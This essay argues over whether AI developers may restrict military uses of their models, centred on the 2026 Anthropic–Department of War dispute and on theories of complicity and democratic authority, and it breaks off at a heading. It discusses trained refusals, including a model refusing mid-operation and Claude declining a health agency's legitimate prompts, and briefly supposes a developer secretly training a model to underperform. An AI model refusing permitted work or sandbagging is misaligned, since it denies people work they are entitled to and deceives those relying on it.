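# The case for AI developers restricting military uses without waiting for state approval

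## What it means for a developer to restrict military use

A developer-side limit is a restriction that the developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) model, rather than a government, places on the model's use. Military use means use by or for armed forces or military intelligence, from office work to choosing targets. The models are mostly large language models, which learn patterns from enormous collections of text and can then write, analyse, program and, when connected to other software, carry out tasks with little supervision. Companies developed them for the general market and also sell them, sometimes in adapted versions, to defence ministries.

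Some of these companies forbid certain military uses although no law requires them to. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, does not permit the US Department of Defense to use Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The department, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025, demanded that Anthropic drop both limits. In March 2026 it designated the company a supply-chain risk, a finding that bars a supplier's products from defence systems and contracts. Anthropic's lawsuit against the department was still open in November 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

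### Fully autonomous weapons and "any lawful use"

A fully autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets with no human decision on each attack. The Department of Defense uses nearly the same definition in Directive 3000.09, its standing policy on autonomy in weapons, which permits such weapons subject to review. A missile that steers itself to a target picked by a person is only semi-autonomous. Anthropic's chief executive makes the same distinction in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He objects to weapons that "take humans out of the loop entirely", but calls partially autonomous weapons like those in use in Ukraine vital to the defence of democracy.

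The definition is less clear in borderline cases. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, complains that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. An operator who watches a weapon and can halt it, but need not approve each shot, does not decide on each attack in the ordinary sense, yet the directive puts such supervised weapons in a separate category. The definition also excludes arrangements in which an officer spends a few seconds approving each target on a model's list, however little the officer's judgement contributes.

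An any-lawful-use term is a contract term that lets the military use a model for anything the law allows. In a January 2026 strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put such language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. He also required models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", a passage quoted in the R Street Institute's *Tech leader*. Defense One (2026) took the order to mean that a use of AI need only meet the legal standard the department applies to force in general.

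A contract term allowing "all lawful purposes" moves the decision about what is permissible from the developer to legislators and government lawyers. The military may then do anything they have not prohibited. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) shows that a contract can still combine this term with named exclusions. OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" together with a bar on using its system to independently direct autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The bar therefore adds no limit beyond those rules. OpenAI maintains that the contract holds the department to the rules as they stood at signing, but in the wording it published on weapons, the only date is in a sentence about testing, not the one about human control. This has some practical importance because in June 2026 President Trump ordered an update within 90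 days of Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomous weapons.

### How a military obtains a model

The simplest route is a direct contract, in which the developer negotiates with the organisation that will use the model and both sides know what they have agreed. For example, in July 2025 the department's digital and AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in Anthropic's lawsuit against the department.

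A military can also get a model through a cloud provider or another platform company that hosts models from several developers. Since March 2025 the department has used Claude Gov, a set of models Anthropic made for national security customers, through partner platforms. The platform company agrees to Anthropic's usage policy, the contract terms that prohibit certain uses of a developer's model. The cloud provider and the department test each new model before it is approved for operations, and Anthropic neither performs nor supervises that testing.

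A defence contractor may build a developer's model into its own product, or use the model to help write software, and sell the result to the armed forces. The developer's agreement is with the contractor, so the limits in that agreement bind the armed forces only if the contractor passes them on. The developer may know little about the finished product.

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own computers without dealing with the developer. This option is open to American forces as well as foreign ones. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the June order already mentioned, Trump told national security agencies to adapt "commercial or open-source AI technologies". A developer can attach a licence to published weights, but it cannot see who is running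 them or take a copy back.

### Five means of restriction

A developer can refuse to sell to armed forces altogether or withhold one product from them. This needs no monitoring, but it stops harmless uses along with harmful ones, and it invites substitution, in which the customer turns to a supplier that will sell. Refusing also has no effect on copies the military already has, and a developer that publishes its model's weights gives up this option.

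A usage policy allows more precise restrictions. Anthropic's excludes certain "applications for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready" and leaves the rest of the market open. A contract can also make permission depend on circumstances, such as whether a person will decide on each attack. These terms are hard to enforce because the developer has to discover a breach and then act on it. OpenAI's stated remedy is to terminate the contract.

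A developer can train a model to refuse certain requests by rewarding it for declining them. The resulting tendency is part of the model's weights, so every copy has it, although someone who holds the weights can often remove it with further training. The model can base a refusal only on the information it is given, and a request to pick out vehicles in an aerial photograph does not show whether an analyst will study the answer or a drone will act on it. Trained refusals are therefore much better suited to blocking requests for instructions to build a nerve agent than to enforcing either of Anthropic's two limits.

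Filters and monitoring operate outside the model. A filter, often called a classifier, is a separate program that checks requests or answers and can block them. Monitoring keeps a record for someone to review. Both can detect patterns that appear only across many requests, if the developer runs them or can read the results. Users may struggle to tell a filter's block from a refusal the model was trained to give. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that Claude declined some of the agency's prompts because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to allow the use.

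Last, a developer can control where the model runs. If the weights stay on servers that the developer or its cloud partner operates, the developer can keep its filters in place and cut off access. It loses both powers if it hands over the weights or lets the customer install them on a vehicle or an aircraft.

#### What still works on a classified network

Most of these means are weaker on classified networks, which are closed government systems for secret information. The best evidence concerns Claude Gov, where the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic's usage policy for the department is "a purely contractual limit", which the company cannot enforce by technical means. Claude Gov has a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot intervene. Anthropic also cannot read the department's prompts,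 or alter or shut down a model after delivery. The government offered nothing to rebut these facts, so the court could treat them as settled.

That leaves Anthropic with the customer's promise, whatever it trained into the model beforehand, and the choice of whether to supply the next version. Judges have disagreed about how much influence this gives Anthropic. The California court stressed that a deployed Claude model is static, and that Anthropic can change it only by training a replacement, which the department tests before use. The federal appeals court in Washington, ruling under a different statute in September 2026, thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The appeals court also accepted as reasonable the department's fear that a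 model might refuse to cooperate during an operation and lead to deaths, according to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). A trained refusal is therefore the developer's most durable technical means of restricting use on a closed network, which is why it is also the one a commander has most reason to worry about.

OpenAI chose a different design for its own classified work. It says that the models run only in the cloud, that it operates and updates the classifiers, and that OpenAI engineers and safety researchers with security clearances take part. It argues that this makes its limits easier to enforce than a usage policy alone, and that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model installed on the device itself, which the agreement does not cover. If the arrangement works as described, a developer can keep filters,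 monitoring and control over where its models run even on a classified network. However, this description comes from OpenAI itself, which published it a day after reaching the deal. The argument about devices is also weaker than it looks, because a model in a distant data centre could still choose targets for a weapon with a working communications link.

Government policy has since moved against this kind of control. The White House memorandum of June 2026 requires agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system on which missions depend, disable it, or materially change it without government knowledge and approval. A classifier that OpenAI runs and can update seems to give the company such an ability, though this depends largely on how officials interpret "prevent use". In software development, the department already wants to control the monitoring itself. MeriTalk's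 *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes rules that took effect in September 2026 and allow AI services to process the department's non-public information only if they reside on its own systems.

### Two senses of "without waiting"

A developer may restrict a military use before any state has ruled on it. The company then contradicts no official decision, like a drug maker that warns against a use no regulator has yet considered. A developer may also restrict a use that its own government has asked it to allow. It then needs a reason to refuse people who have public authority and, in a democracy, an electoral mandate.

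Two of Anthropic's limits on military use were in force while the department vetted the company for 18 months and cleared it for top-secret work, and the department raised no security objection to them. Then, in autumn 2025, the department asked for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two unchanged.

The two situations can also overlap. A defence ministry that insists on a contract term speaks for the executive, but the legislature may have taken no position. Refusing the ministry's terms is a commercial decision, and Amodei accepted that the department could choose another supplier. Defying a legal order would be more serious. Hegseth raised the prospect of such an order in February 2026 when he threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which he said could compel Anthropic to supply Claude without its restrictions.

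### Whose military

Limits on foreign or unknown users raise fewer difficulties. Amodei reports that Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, which the US government also wanted. A developer cannot check who an anonymous customer is or why they are asking, so caution needs little further justification.

Neither reason applies to the armed forces of a developer's own country, which are identifiable and answer to courts and elected leaders. Anthropic's terms reflect the difference. By January 2026, its policy for the department had fewer restrictions than its commercial policy and permitted analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. The remaining dispute is over a few uses that the company denies even to a customer it knows and broadly supports.

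### The four arguments

Complicity is moral responsibility for contributing to a wrong that someone else commits. The first premise of the argument from complicity is that some military uses of a model are wrong even where the law allows them. The second is that anyone who knowingly supplies the means for a wrong shares responsibility for it, even if a government permits it. The developer should therefore refuse those uses now. Amodei appeals to something like this when he writes that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree. The second premise needs testing through ethical theory, especially for a supplier several steps removed from the act. Case records can show what developers knew about how customers used their models.

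The argument about adversaries concerns global catastrophic risk, the risk of worldwide harm from events such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. Its proponents say that states judge military technology mainly by whether it puts them ahead of their rivals, and so give too little weight to the dangers their competition creates for everyone. They say developers can weigh those dangers and should limit the uses that add to them. Researchers can model states' incentives to test whether competition would lead to this neglect, and study policy documents to see whether it occurs. Anthropic's limits illustrate the argument poorly, because surveillance of Americans is not a global catastrophe and Amodei wants AI to help defeat "autocratic adversaries".

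The argument from regulatory lag, the time between a technology's coming into use and binding rules for it, holds that developers should set limits until the law catches up. Armed forces adopt models faster than legislatures write rules, serious harm can happen in the meantime, and a developer can act immediately. Amodei's example is that US agencies can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, under law written before AI could combine those records into a picture of a person's life. The natural way to test the claim of a lag is to compare the dates of deployments with the dates of statutes. The argument supports only temporary limits, and it is weaker if a legislature considers a use and decides to allow it.

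The argument from knowledge is that a model's fitness for a task depends on how it behaves and fails, its developer understands this better than any customer, and anyone who knows a product is unfit should withhold it. In an email to the department in January 2026, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's proposals came from its understanding of "how these particular models behave", and denied wanting to second-guess military expertise. Experiments could test whether models fail at military tasks in the ways developers predict. To support the argument, they would also have to show that developers see failures the department's own testers miss, because those testers know the operational setting and can observe the model in places where Anthropic cannot.

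## Ethical theory: is a developer complicit in what a military does with its model?

The argument from complicity depends on what makes the supplier of a tool share responsibility for a wrong someone else commits with it. Some philosophers hold that an accomplice must be able to affect the outcome, while others hold that taking part is enough. They also disagree about whether an accomplice must share the wrongdoer's aims. Whether an AI developer is complicit may therefore depend on which account is used.

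### What complicity requires

The philosopher Christopher Kutz rejects the common assumptions that people are responsible for a harm only if they made a difference to it and only if they could have controlled whether it happened. In a talk described in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, he pointed out that groups do very serious harm even when each member can truthfully say "I made no difference". His dissertation, *Complicity* (1996), dealt with bureaucracies and companies, where most of the people behind a large harm are distant from it or contribute little.

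In *Complicity: Ethics and Law for a Collective Age* (2000), Kutz argues that anyone who intentionally takes part in a collective wrong is accountable for what the whole group does, whether or not his own part changed anything. This accountability depends on a participatory intention, which *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* defines as an individual intention with a collective content. A lookout who means to do his share of a robbery is accountable for the robbery even if no police officer came near. Kutz also raises the harder case of a gun dealer who failed to check a customer's police record, as he should have, and unknowingly armed a robbery. The dealer helped to cause the crime without intending to take part in any joint act.

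Unlike a company that sells model access to anyone with a credit card, Anthropic does not resemble the dealer. Amodei writes that he believes deeply in using AI to defend the United States and other democracies, and that the company worked "proactively" to get its models into the department, which looks like an intention to take part in a collective project. Kutz's account therefore applies more easily to a committed supplier than to an indifferent one. But it may apply too widely, since a participant in national defence as a whole could be accountable for wrongs in which her product played no role. The account supports a narrow limit only if one defines the shared project as a particular weapons or surveillance programme.

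Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin take nearly the opposite view. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), they count an act as complicity only if it could at least help cause someone else's wrong. An act that could make no causal difference may still be blameworthy for other reasons. Their mental requirement is weaker than Kutz's. It is enough that the contributor knew, or could and should have known, that he was contributing to a wrong. He need not share the wrongdoer's purpose or join in a common action. They distinguish accomplices from co-principals, whose own acts make up part of the wrong, like the pilots who together carry out a firebombing.

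Their formula for the blame attached to an act of complicity has four inputs:

blame = f(badness of the wrong, responsibility for contributing, extent of the contribution, extent of shared purpose)

Contributors are to blame only if they acted voluntarily, knew they were contributing, and knew that the act they contributed to was wrong. Again, "could and should have known" counts as knowledge. *What is complicity?*, a set of notes on the book, gives the example of a bank teller who is complicit but blameless because robbers force them to hand over the money. Contributing is worse if the contributor shares the wrongdoer's purpose, but one who doesn't can still be to blame.

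The extent of a contribution depends on how close it is to the wrong, whether the contributor can reverse it, what part the contributor played in the planning and, above all, how central the contribution is. Lepora and Goodin list the ways the wrong could happen and weight each by its probability. They define centrality as the share of the total weight that belongs to the ways in which the contribution is essential. Suppose an army is going to carry out an unjustified strike, with a 50% chance of using one developer's model, a 30% chance of using a rival's and a 20% chance of using no such model. The developer's centrality is 0.5. If the rival's product improves and the chances become 20%, 60% and 20%, centrality falls to 0.2, so the availability of substitutes reduces the developer's complicity but does not eliminate it.

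In Catholic moral theology, cooperation in a wrong is formal if the helper shares the wrongdoer's intention and material if not. Formal cooperation is never permitted, but material cooperation can be, if the helper has a serious enough reason and their own act is not wrong in itself. The reason must be weightier if the wrong is grave, if the help is close to it, or if the wrongdoer could not manage without the help. Lepora and Goodin include most of these considerations, but they treat shared purpose as increasing blame, whereas in the Catholic scheme it rules the act out.

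### One model, three uses

An army that uses a single model might mostly fight lawfully but sometimes commit wrongs, such as attacks that kill far more civilians than any military purpose could justify.

When the model drafts supply orders, it is hard even to identify a wrong it contributes to, because fuel and rations support everything an army does. If one of the supplied units later massacres prisoners, the wrong is extremely grave, but the developer had no reason to expect it, clerks or ordinary software could have written the same orders, and many people made decisions between the order and the killing. The developer therefore bears almost no blame. This would change if the army's main activity were wrongful. Lepora and Goodin discuss the case of a Nazi postman whose deliveries included death sentences and plans for the Holocaust. A supplier who knows he is keeping a genocide running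 cannot excuse himself by saying he only does paperwork.

Ranking targets for a person to approve is more serious, and armed forces are already practising something like it. CBS News watched American forces on exercise in Morocco use AI-assisted targeting systems, including some linked to Maven, the Pentagon's AI platform. A justified strike involves no wrong, so nobody can be complicit in it, however much the model contributed. The question of complicity arises only for unjustified strikes, for example those that are unjustified because an officer approved a list without checking it.

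The gravity of those strikes is high. The developer knows that some will occur, although on a closed network it never learns which. Lepora and Goodin's standard would excuse a developer for not knowing about prompts it cannot read, but not for choosing not to ask what the customer wanted the model for. Centrality depends on how carefully the officer reviews each target. The model is one influence among several if she studies the evidence, but its list largely determines who dies if she has only a few seconds for each name. Anthropic cannot alter or withdraw a model once the department has it on a classified network, so its contribution is irreversible. In the developer's favour, it wants the army to hit combatants and not civilians.

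When no human decides on each attack, the model's output determines the target, so the developer's contribution is central to every wrongful attack the weapon makes. The developer also has a much clearer idea of what may go wrong. Amodei has stated publicly that frontier models are "simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons, so Anthropic could hardly plead ignorance. In Crux's *Prominent Catholic thinkers pen brief for embattled AI giant Anthropic* (2026), Joseph Vukov, a philosopher at Loyola University Chicago, asks whom to blame if no human takes part in a bad decision. This is a problem for the complicity argument, because an accomplice needs a principal, someone who commits the wrong. The best candidate is the commander who deploys a weapon known to be unreliable. The commander's wrong is then recklessness, even if by luck the weapon hits only soldiers.

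Gravity, knowledge and centrality all increase from the supply orders to the autonomous weapon, while the developer's purpose hardly changes. Anthropic places its limit between targets an officer approves in a few seconds and targets no officer approves, but the difference between careful approval and a few seconds' approval could easily matter more. A developer that took these factors seriously would want to know how long officers have to consider each target, as well as whether an officer is involved.

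Mass surveillance of Americans, the other use Anthropic refuses, scores high on centrality for a different reason. According to Crux, Dean Ball, who advised the Trump White House on AI in 2025, told Ezra Klein that officials lack the staff to analyse the data they can already buy. If he is right, the capacity to analyse that data was the only thing officials lacked, and the model supplies it.

A developer that runs its own monitoring, or places engineers with security clearances alongside the customer, as OpenAI says it does, is better able to stop a wrongful use. It also has less excuse for letting the use continue, because it knows more and is more closely involved. This gives developers an incentive to avoid oversight. But choosing to stay ignorant would not clear them of blame, because ignorance is a defence only for a developer that could not reasonably have found out.

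In Catholic moral theology, supplying a general model under an any-lawful-use term would normally be material cooperation, because the developer does not intend the wrongful uses. This is harder to say of a developer that adapts a model specifically to select human targets without a human decision, because if such weapons are wrong in themselves, that developer intends the feature that makes them wrong.

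### The theologians' brief of March 2026

Fourteen Catholic scholars hold that such weapons are wrong in themselves. They supported Anthropic in the California court on 13 March 2026 and filed a brief on its side in the federal appeals court in Washington three days later (Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists, 2026). They wrote as individuals, not on behalf of the Church.

Their main argument about weapons comes from *jus in bello*, the part of just war teaching that deals with conduct in war. For a violent act to be justified, a person must judge in the particular case that the force is proportionate to a legitimate military goal and that the attack respects the immunity of noncombatants. These judgements require practical wisdom, which the scholars contrast with "mere pattern matching". A weapon that selects and engages targets without meaningful human oversight therefore cannot meet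 these conditions, however accurate it is. The scholars add, as less authoritative reasons, that such weapons obscure who is responsible and speed up decisions until human involvement may become impossible.

On surveillance, they accept that privacy is not an absolute right, but object that a government which collects private communications on a mass scale treats people as objects and their relationships as data. They also appeal to subsidiarity, the Catholic principle that decisions belong with the smallest and most local body competent to make them. Mass surveillance moves the power to watch and judge people to a remote central authority.

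The scholars call their position on weapons "more strident than Anthropic's". Amodei objects that today's models are unreliable and that proper safeguards do not yet exist. He thinks fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", and he offered to work with the department on making them more reliable. The scholars would reject even a perfectly reliable one. They mention reliability only to show sympathy with Anthropic, contrasting current models with the standard of the self-driving car company Waymo, which by their account expects its cars to be at least ten times safer than human drivers. Brian Patrick Green, one of the brief's four principal authors, told Crux that the Church and the company may at some point no longer agree.

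The weak point is the step from "a human must judge proportionality" to "a human must judge each attack". A commander who sends an autonomous weapon against warships in an empty stretch of sea could claim to have judged proportionality and the risk to civilians in advance for the whole mission. The scholars would have to show that an advance judgement is too general to count. That seems right for a crowded city but less obviously right for the open sea.

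Pope Leo XIV has since agreed with the scholars' conclusion about delegated killing but doubted the just war theory from which they derived it. In his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV (2026) wrote that people must not leave decisions to kill to "opaque or automated processes" (quoted in Human Rights Watch, *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War*, 2026). The word "opaque" could cover a model that ranks targets for a hurried officer as well as a fully autonomous weapon. OSV News (2026) reports that he also described just war theory as "outdated", except for self-defence in the strictest sense.

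The scholars mostly defend the first premise of the complicity argument, that certain uses are wrong even if legal. They say little about how a supplier comes to share in the wrong, and they never distinguish formal from material cooperation. Charles Camosy, another principal author, discusses the supplier's role in The Catholic University of America's interview *Autonomous Weapons vs. Moral Agents*. He believes that producers and distributors keep "some significant and ongoing moral relationship" to their products and how people use them. He compares the developer to a Catholic hospital with a federal contract. If the government wanted to rewrite the contract to require the hospital to prescribe contraceptive pills for non-medical birth control, he thinks the hospital should refuse. But the hospital would be writing the prescriptions itself, while a developer supplies something that other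 people use, so the comparison makes the developer's involvement look more direct than it is.

### If someone else will supply it

The standard challenge to any refusal is that a less scrupulous supplier will take the business. Williams (1973), in *A critique of utilitarianism*, imagined George, a newly qualified chemist in poor health who has small children and cannot find work. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George opposes such research, but if he declines, the job will go to someone without scruples who will pursue the work more zealously. A utilitarian, who judges an act by its results for everyone's welfare, has to tell George to accept, because his family will be better off and the research will go more slowly.

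Williams objected that utilitarians make George as responsible for what his rival would do as for what he does himself. They also require him to treat his deepest commitments as one more preference to add into the total, and Williams thought nobody could live that way and keep his integrity. He did not think integrity should always decide the matter, though. In his companion case, a soldier about to shoot twenty villagers offers a traveller, Jim, the chance to save nineteen by shooting one himself, and Williams thought the utilitarian was probably right that Jim should shoot. Critics object that even in George's case, the appeal to integrity puts George's moral purity ahead of the people whom the rival's weapons would kill.

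Glover (1975) took the consequentialist side in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". He held that an act that changes nothing is not wrong, but that people are far too quick to claim their acts change nothing. He imagined a hundred bandits who raid a village, each taking one villager's plate of a hundred beans. The following week, each bandit takes one bean from every plate. No villager could notice the loss of a single bean, but they all go as hungry as before. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for his fraction of the total harm, which is 100 of the 10,000 beans, or one whole lunch. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of lecture notes, calls this the principle of divisibility.

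This reply from collective harm works when many suppliers each add a little, as when dozens of firms provide the data, software and computing for one surveillance system. It does not work in George's case, because someone else would take his place. Similarly, if another bandit would take the absent one's beans, staying at home leaves the victims with no more food. Kutz's principle does apply to George, because it does not require his participation to make a difference, but a consequentialist will not accept that principle.

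Glover's idea of spirals, in which a small effect feeds on itself, offers another reason to refuse. A political party that loses votes looks like a lost cause and so loses more. Similarly, one developer's refusal could make it easier for the next to refuse. Whether this happens is an empirical question, and OpenAI's acceptance of "all lawful purposes" shows that it does not always happen.

The political philosopher James Christensen has examined the excuse that another seller would have supplied the same weapons. After Hong Kong's police fired British tear gas at protesters in 2014, the foreign secretary, Philip Hammond, remarked that they could have bought it from the United States. *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm* (Christensen 2020) points out that buyers usually choose a supplier for better quality or price, so a seller should presume that the sale makes a difference unless the evidence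 shows otherwise. The presumption seems fair for Claude, which Amodei credits with "substantial value" to the armed forces. Christensen also sketches an objection that applies even if the sale makes no difference, which is that the seller treats the vulnerability of the regime's victims as an opportunity for gain. He prefers the reply that a sale can express something harmful to the victims, which adds to the physical harm that any other seller's weapons would have done.

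Christensen writes about oppressive and aggressive regimes, including states likely to use the weapons against their own people. His replies apply better to mass domestic surveillance than to weapons for a democracy's defence.

### Can a company be complicit?

George is a person, but a developer is a company, which may not literally have intentions or knowledge. Philosophers who think that companies are moral agents, such as Peter French, point to the procedures by which a company turns many people's views into a decision that belongs to none of them individually. For example, staff draft a usage policy, executives approve it, and it remains in force after all of them have left. Sceptics answer that only people can intend anything or act on a moral reason.

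Camosy says that companies are not people in the full moral sense, especially when their legal structure puts shareholders' interests above almost everything else, though he admits that business ethicists could answer this question better than he can. But he says the human beings who run companies form intentions and bear responsibility for what the organisation produces. That is enough for the complicity argument, because if the executive who signs a contract and the engineers who adapt the model would be complicit, they have reason to refuse, whether or not the company is an agent in its own right.

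*Complicity and Conditions of Agency* argues that complicity depends partly on a person's professional role, since a role can depend on the principles of the organisation that defines it. On this view, an engineer whose job is to keep a model working on a military network is more complicit than a colleague who improves the consumer version.

Williams's appeal to integrity also fits the employees better than the firm. A company has no conscience to become alienated from, and its owners or managers can rewrite its founding values. Christopher Olah, an Anthropic co-founder who spoke at the launch of the pope's encyclical, acknowledged that AI companies face incentives that "can sometimes conflict with doing the right thing", quoted in Al Jazeera's *What has Pope Leo warned about AI*.

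### Four objections

#### A general-purpose supplier is too remote

Mikhail Kalashnikov, who designed the AK-47, said in old age that he did not worry when people used his guns for national liberation or defence, but that the killing of peaceful people distressed him. Philosophy Now's *No Consolation For Kalashnikov* contrasts the rifle's use by North Vietnamese forces, in what was on one reading a just war, with its use in the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Kalashnikov could not choose which of these wars his rifle was used in, and a developer that has published its model's weights is in much the same position, although it chose to publish them.

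A developer negotiating a contract is in a different position because it knows the customer and can discuss the uses. If a ministry asks it to delete an exclusion for fully autonomous weapons, it can no longer call those weapons an unforeseeable misuse, even if the ministry has no current plan to build them. Remoteness is therefore a poor defence for a use that the contract names, though it remains a good one for paperwork such as supply orders. Leo XIV replies more broadly that no technology is neutral, because the people who design, fund, govern and use it shape its character. This may be true, but it applies to supply orders as much as to weapons, so it cannot show where a limit belongs.

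#### Refusing can cost lives

A more capable model might distinguish a school from a barracks more reliably than the product that replaces it. Lepora and Goodin take this kind of worry seriously. Their book opens with a young soldier who asked Lepora whether he should use condoms when committing rape. She answered yes, then wondered whether she had become complicit. They conclude that contributing to another's wrong "may be the best thing to do in a bad situation". A review of the book treats Oskar Schindler, who contributed to the Nazi war effort while protecting Jews from the Holocaust, as the prime example. Mellema (2016), in *Complicity and Moral Accountability*, disagrees and considers an accomplice's contribution always blameworthy.

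On Lepora and Goodin's view, which seems the more plausible in Schindler's case, complicity counts against supplying a model but does not rule it out. The developer has to compare the wrongs it would contribute to with the harm that refusing would do. If Amodei is right about reliability, the comparison favours refusing to supply today's models for fully autonomous weapons, because an unreliable weapon is unlikely to save lives. Anthropic's reason for refusing weakens as models improve, and it would largely disappear if an autonomous weapon killed fewer civilians than soldiers do. The theologians would still refuse, but they would have to explain why keeping human judgement justifies the additional deaths.

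#### A lawful state takes over the responsibility

Soldiers and contractors in a state with courts and elections can reasonably leave many decisions to those institutions. But a legal act can still be wrong, and US law leaves much open, including the use of fully autonomous weapons, which it does not prohibit. Department policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a 2018 government paper quoted by Crux described "appropriate" as a flexible term, with no fixed level that suits every context.

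Lepora and Goodin also give a reason to doubt that responsibility moves up the chain of command and leaves the supplier with none. In one of their examples, Sam threatens to kill Jim's wife unless Jim shoots a woman. Jim does the worse thing, but he acts under duress, so Sam is more to blame. An accomplice's blame depends on how bad the wrong is and on his own part in it, not on how blameworthy the person who commits it is. So even if an officer is excused because she followed lawful orders, that does not excuse the developer.

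The state can remove a developer's responsibility by compelling it to act. If Defense Secretary Hegseth had used the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions, the company would have been closer to the bank teller's position. Losing a contract is not compulsion of that kind. The objection has some force where citizens reasonably disagree about whether a use is wrong, since a democratic decision may then deserve deference, but that is a claim about political authority rather than complicity.

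#### The line is arbitrary

Anthropic permits offensive cyber operations, supports partially autonomous weapons, and has offered to help develop fully autonomous ones. A critic may ask why it then refuses two further uses. Part of the answer is that complicity comes in degrees. Any line will separate cases that are nearly alike, and accepting one use doesn't make it a mistake to refuse a worse one. The offer of joint research is also consistent with Anthropic's stated reason for its refusal. If the wrong is deploying an unreliable weapon, working to make it reliable before deployment doesn't contribute to that wrong. The theologians would still consider the research cooperation with something wrong in itself.

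The objection is harder to answer for cyber operations. An attack on a power grid can cut off hospitals, and a model that finds the weakness and writes the attack software makes a very central contribution. Some offensive cyber work is therefore closer to autonomous weapons than to supply orders in gravity and centrality. Anthropic could reply that people direct these operations, but a commander also directs the deployment of an autonomous weapon. Complicity alone does not explain why the company limits autonomous weapons but not these cyber operations. It justifies the weapons limit mainly on grounds of reliability, so it would need to show that its models are reliable enough for the cyber operations it allows.

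### Refusing one's own part

Even where the complicity argument succeeds, it gives a developer a reason to keep its own model out of a wrongful use, but no reason to stop the armed forces from doing the same thing by other means. Anyone who wants to reduce the number of autonomous weapons therefore needs an argument about consequences.

Amodei mostly keeps to this boundary. He accepts that the department makes military decisions, and he says that Anthropic has never objected to a particular operation. A contract term that allows Claude to plan operations but not to select targets without a human decision still counts as withholding, because the department can select targets by other means. But refusing to supply logistics software until the department gave up autonomous weapons would be a boycott meant to change policy, because supplying it would make the developer complicit in almost nothing.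 A developer that secretly trained a model to perform badly at military tasks would also be trying to control what the armed forces can do, and would be deceiving its customer.

Complicity is harder to judge when a supplier leaves. Amodei promised that if the department dropped Anthropic, the company would help it move smoothly to another provider and keep its models available for as long as required. If the new provider permits the uses that Anthropic refused, that help contributes slightly to those uses. Lepora and Goodin set a low threshold for complicity, so Anthropic would have to justify its help. It has a good justification, because abrupt withdrawal could endanger people in missions already under way and the handover is remote from any later wrong. If Anthropic instead obstructed the handover to keep the department from obtaining such weapons, it would need to show that a company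 is entitled to make that decision for the state.

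## Political theory and opinion surveys: who is entitled to set the limits?

Citizens of a democracy disagree about which military uses of AI are wrong, and they elect governments partly to settle such disagreements. The most serious objection to developers setting limits is that they take over a decision that belongs to elected officials. This would be a problem even if the developers were right about the ethics, so the argument from complicity is not enough to answer it.

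### The objection from democratic authority

Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, told reporters that Anthropic should "cross the Rubicon" and let the department dictate how it used the technology, according to the encyclopedia article *Anthropic–United States Department of Defense dispute*. An opinion article in The Washington Times (2026) supports this position by arguing that elected leaders and the civilians they appoint bear the moral and political responsibility for using force and answer to voters, whereas contractors do not. It adds that private industry also supplied radar, jet engines and GPS, none of which came with "corporate veto power over military use".

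Joel Thayer (2026) makes a narrower claim in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports President Trump's agenda. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but thinks it cannot reasonably expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

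Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril, told an interviewer that anyone who wants a defence company to go beyond the law in choosing whom it works with does not believe in "this democratic experiment" and wants a "corporatocracy", Fortune (2026) reported. Axios' *Luckey says Pentagon could have been "more forceful" against Anthropic* (2026) reports that he also backed the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic and would have reacted more strongly himself. His argument could still be right even though he gains from being known as a supplier who sets no conditions, since his company competes for defence contracts.

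Amodei has compared AI to nuclear weapons. In *Anthropic and Alignment*, Ben Thompson (2026), who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argues that if the comparison is right, the US government cannot tolerate a company that keeps control of the technology. He therefore calls Anthropic's position "fundamentally misaligned with reality". This is mostly a prediction about what states will do. A dictatorship would react in the same way, so the argument does not show that a government is entitled to control the technology.

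The objection holds even if Anthropic is right about autonomous weapons. Suppose a developer with large business interests in China forbade the use of its model in the defence of Taiwan. Many people who admire Anthropic's limits would be alarmed, yet that developer would be using the same power. An executive's opinion about war deserves no more weight than any other citizen's, but control of something the armed forces need can give it far more, and voters cannot remove the executive. Anyone who defends such limits therefore has to explain why companies in general may set them, including companies whose values they reject.

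### Declining to supply

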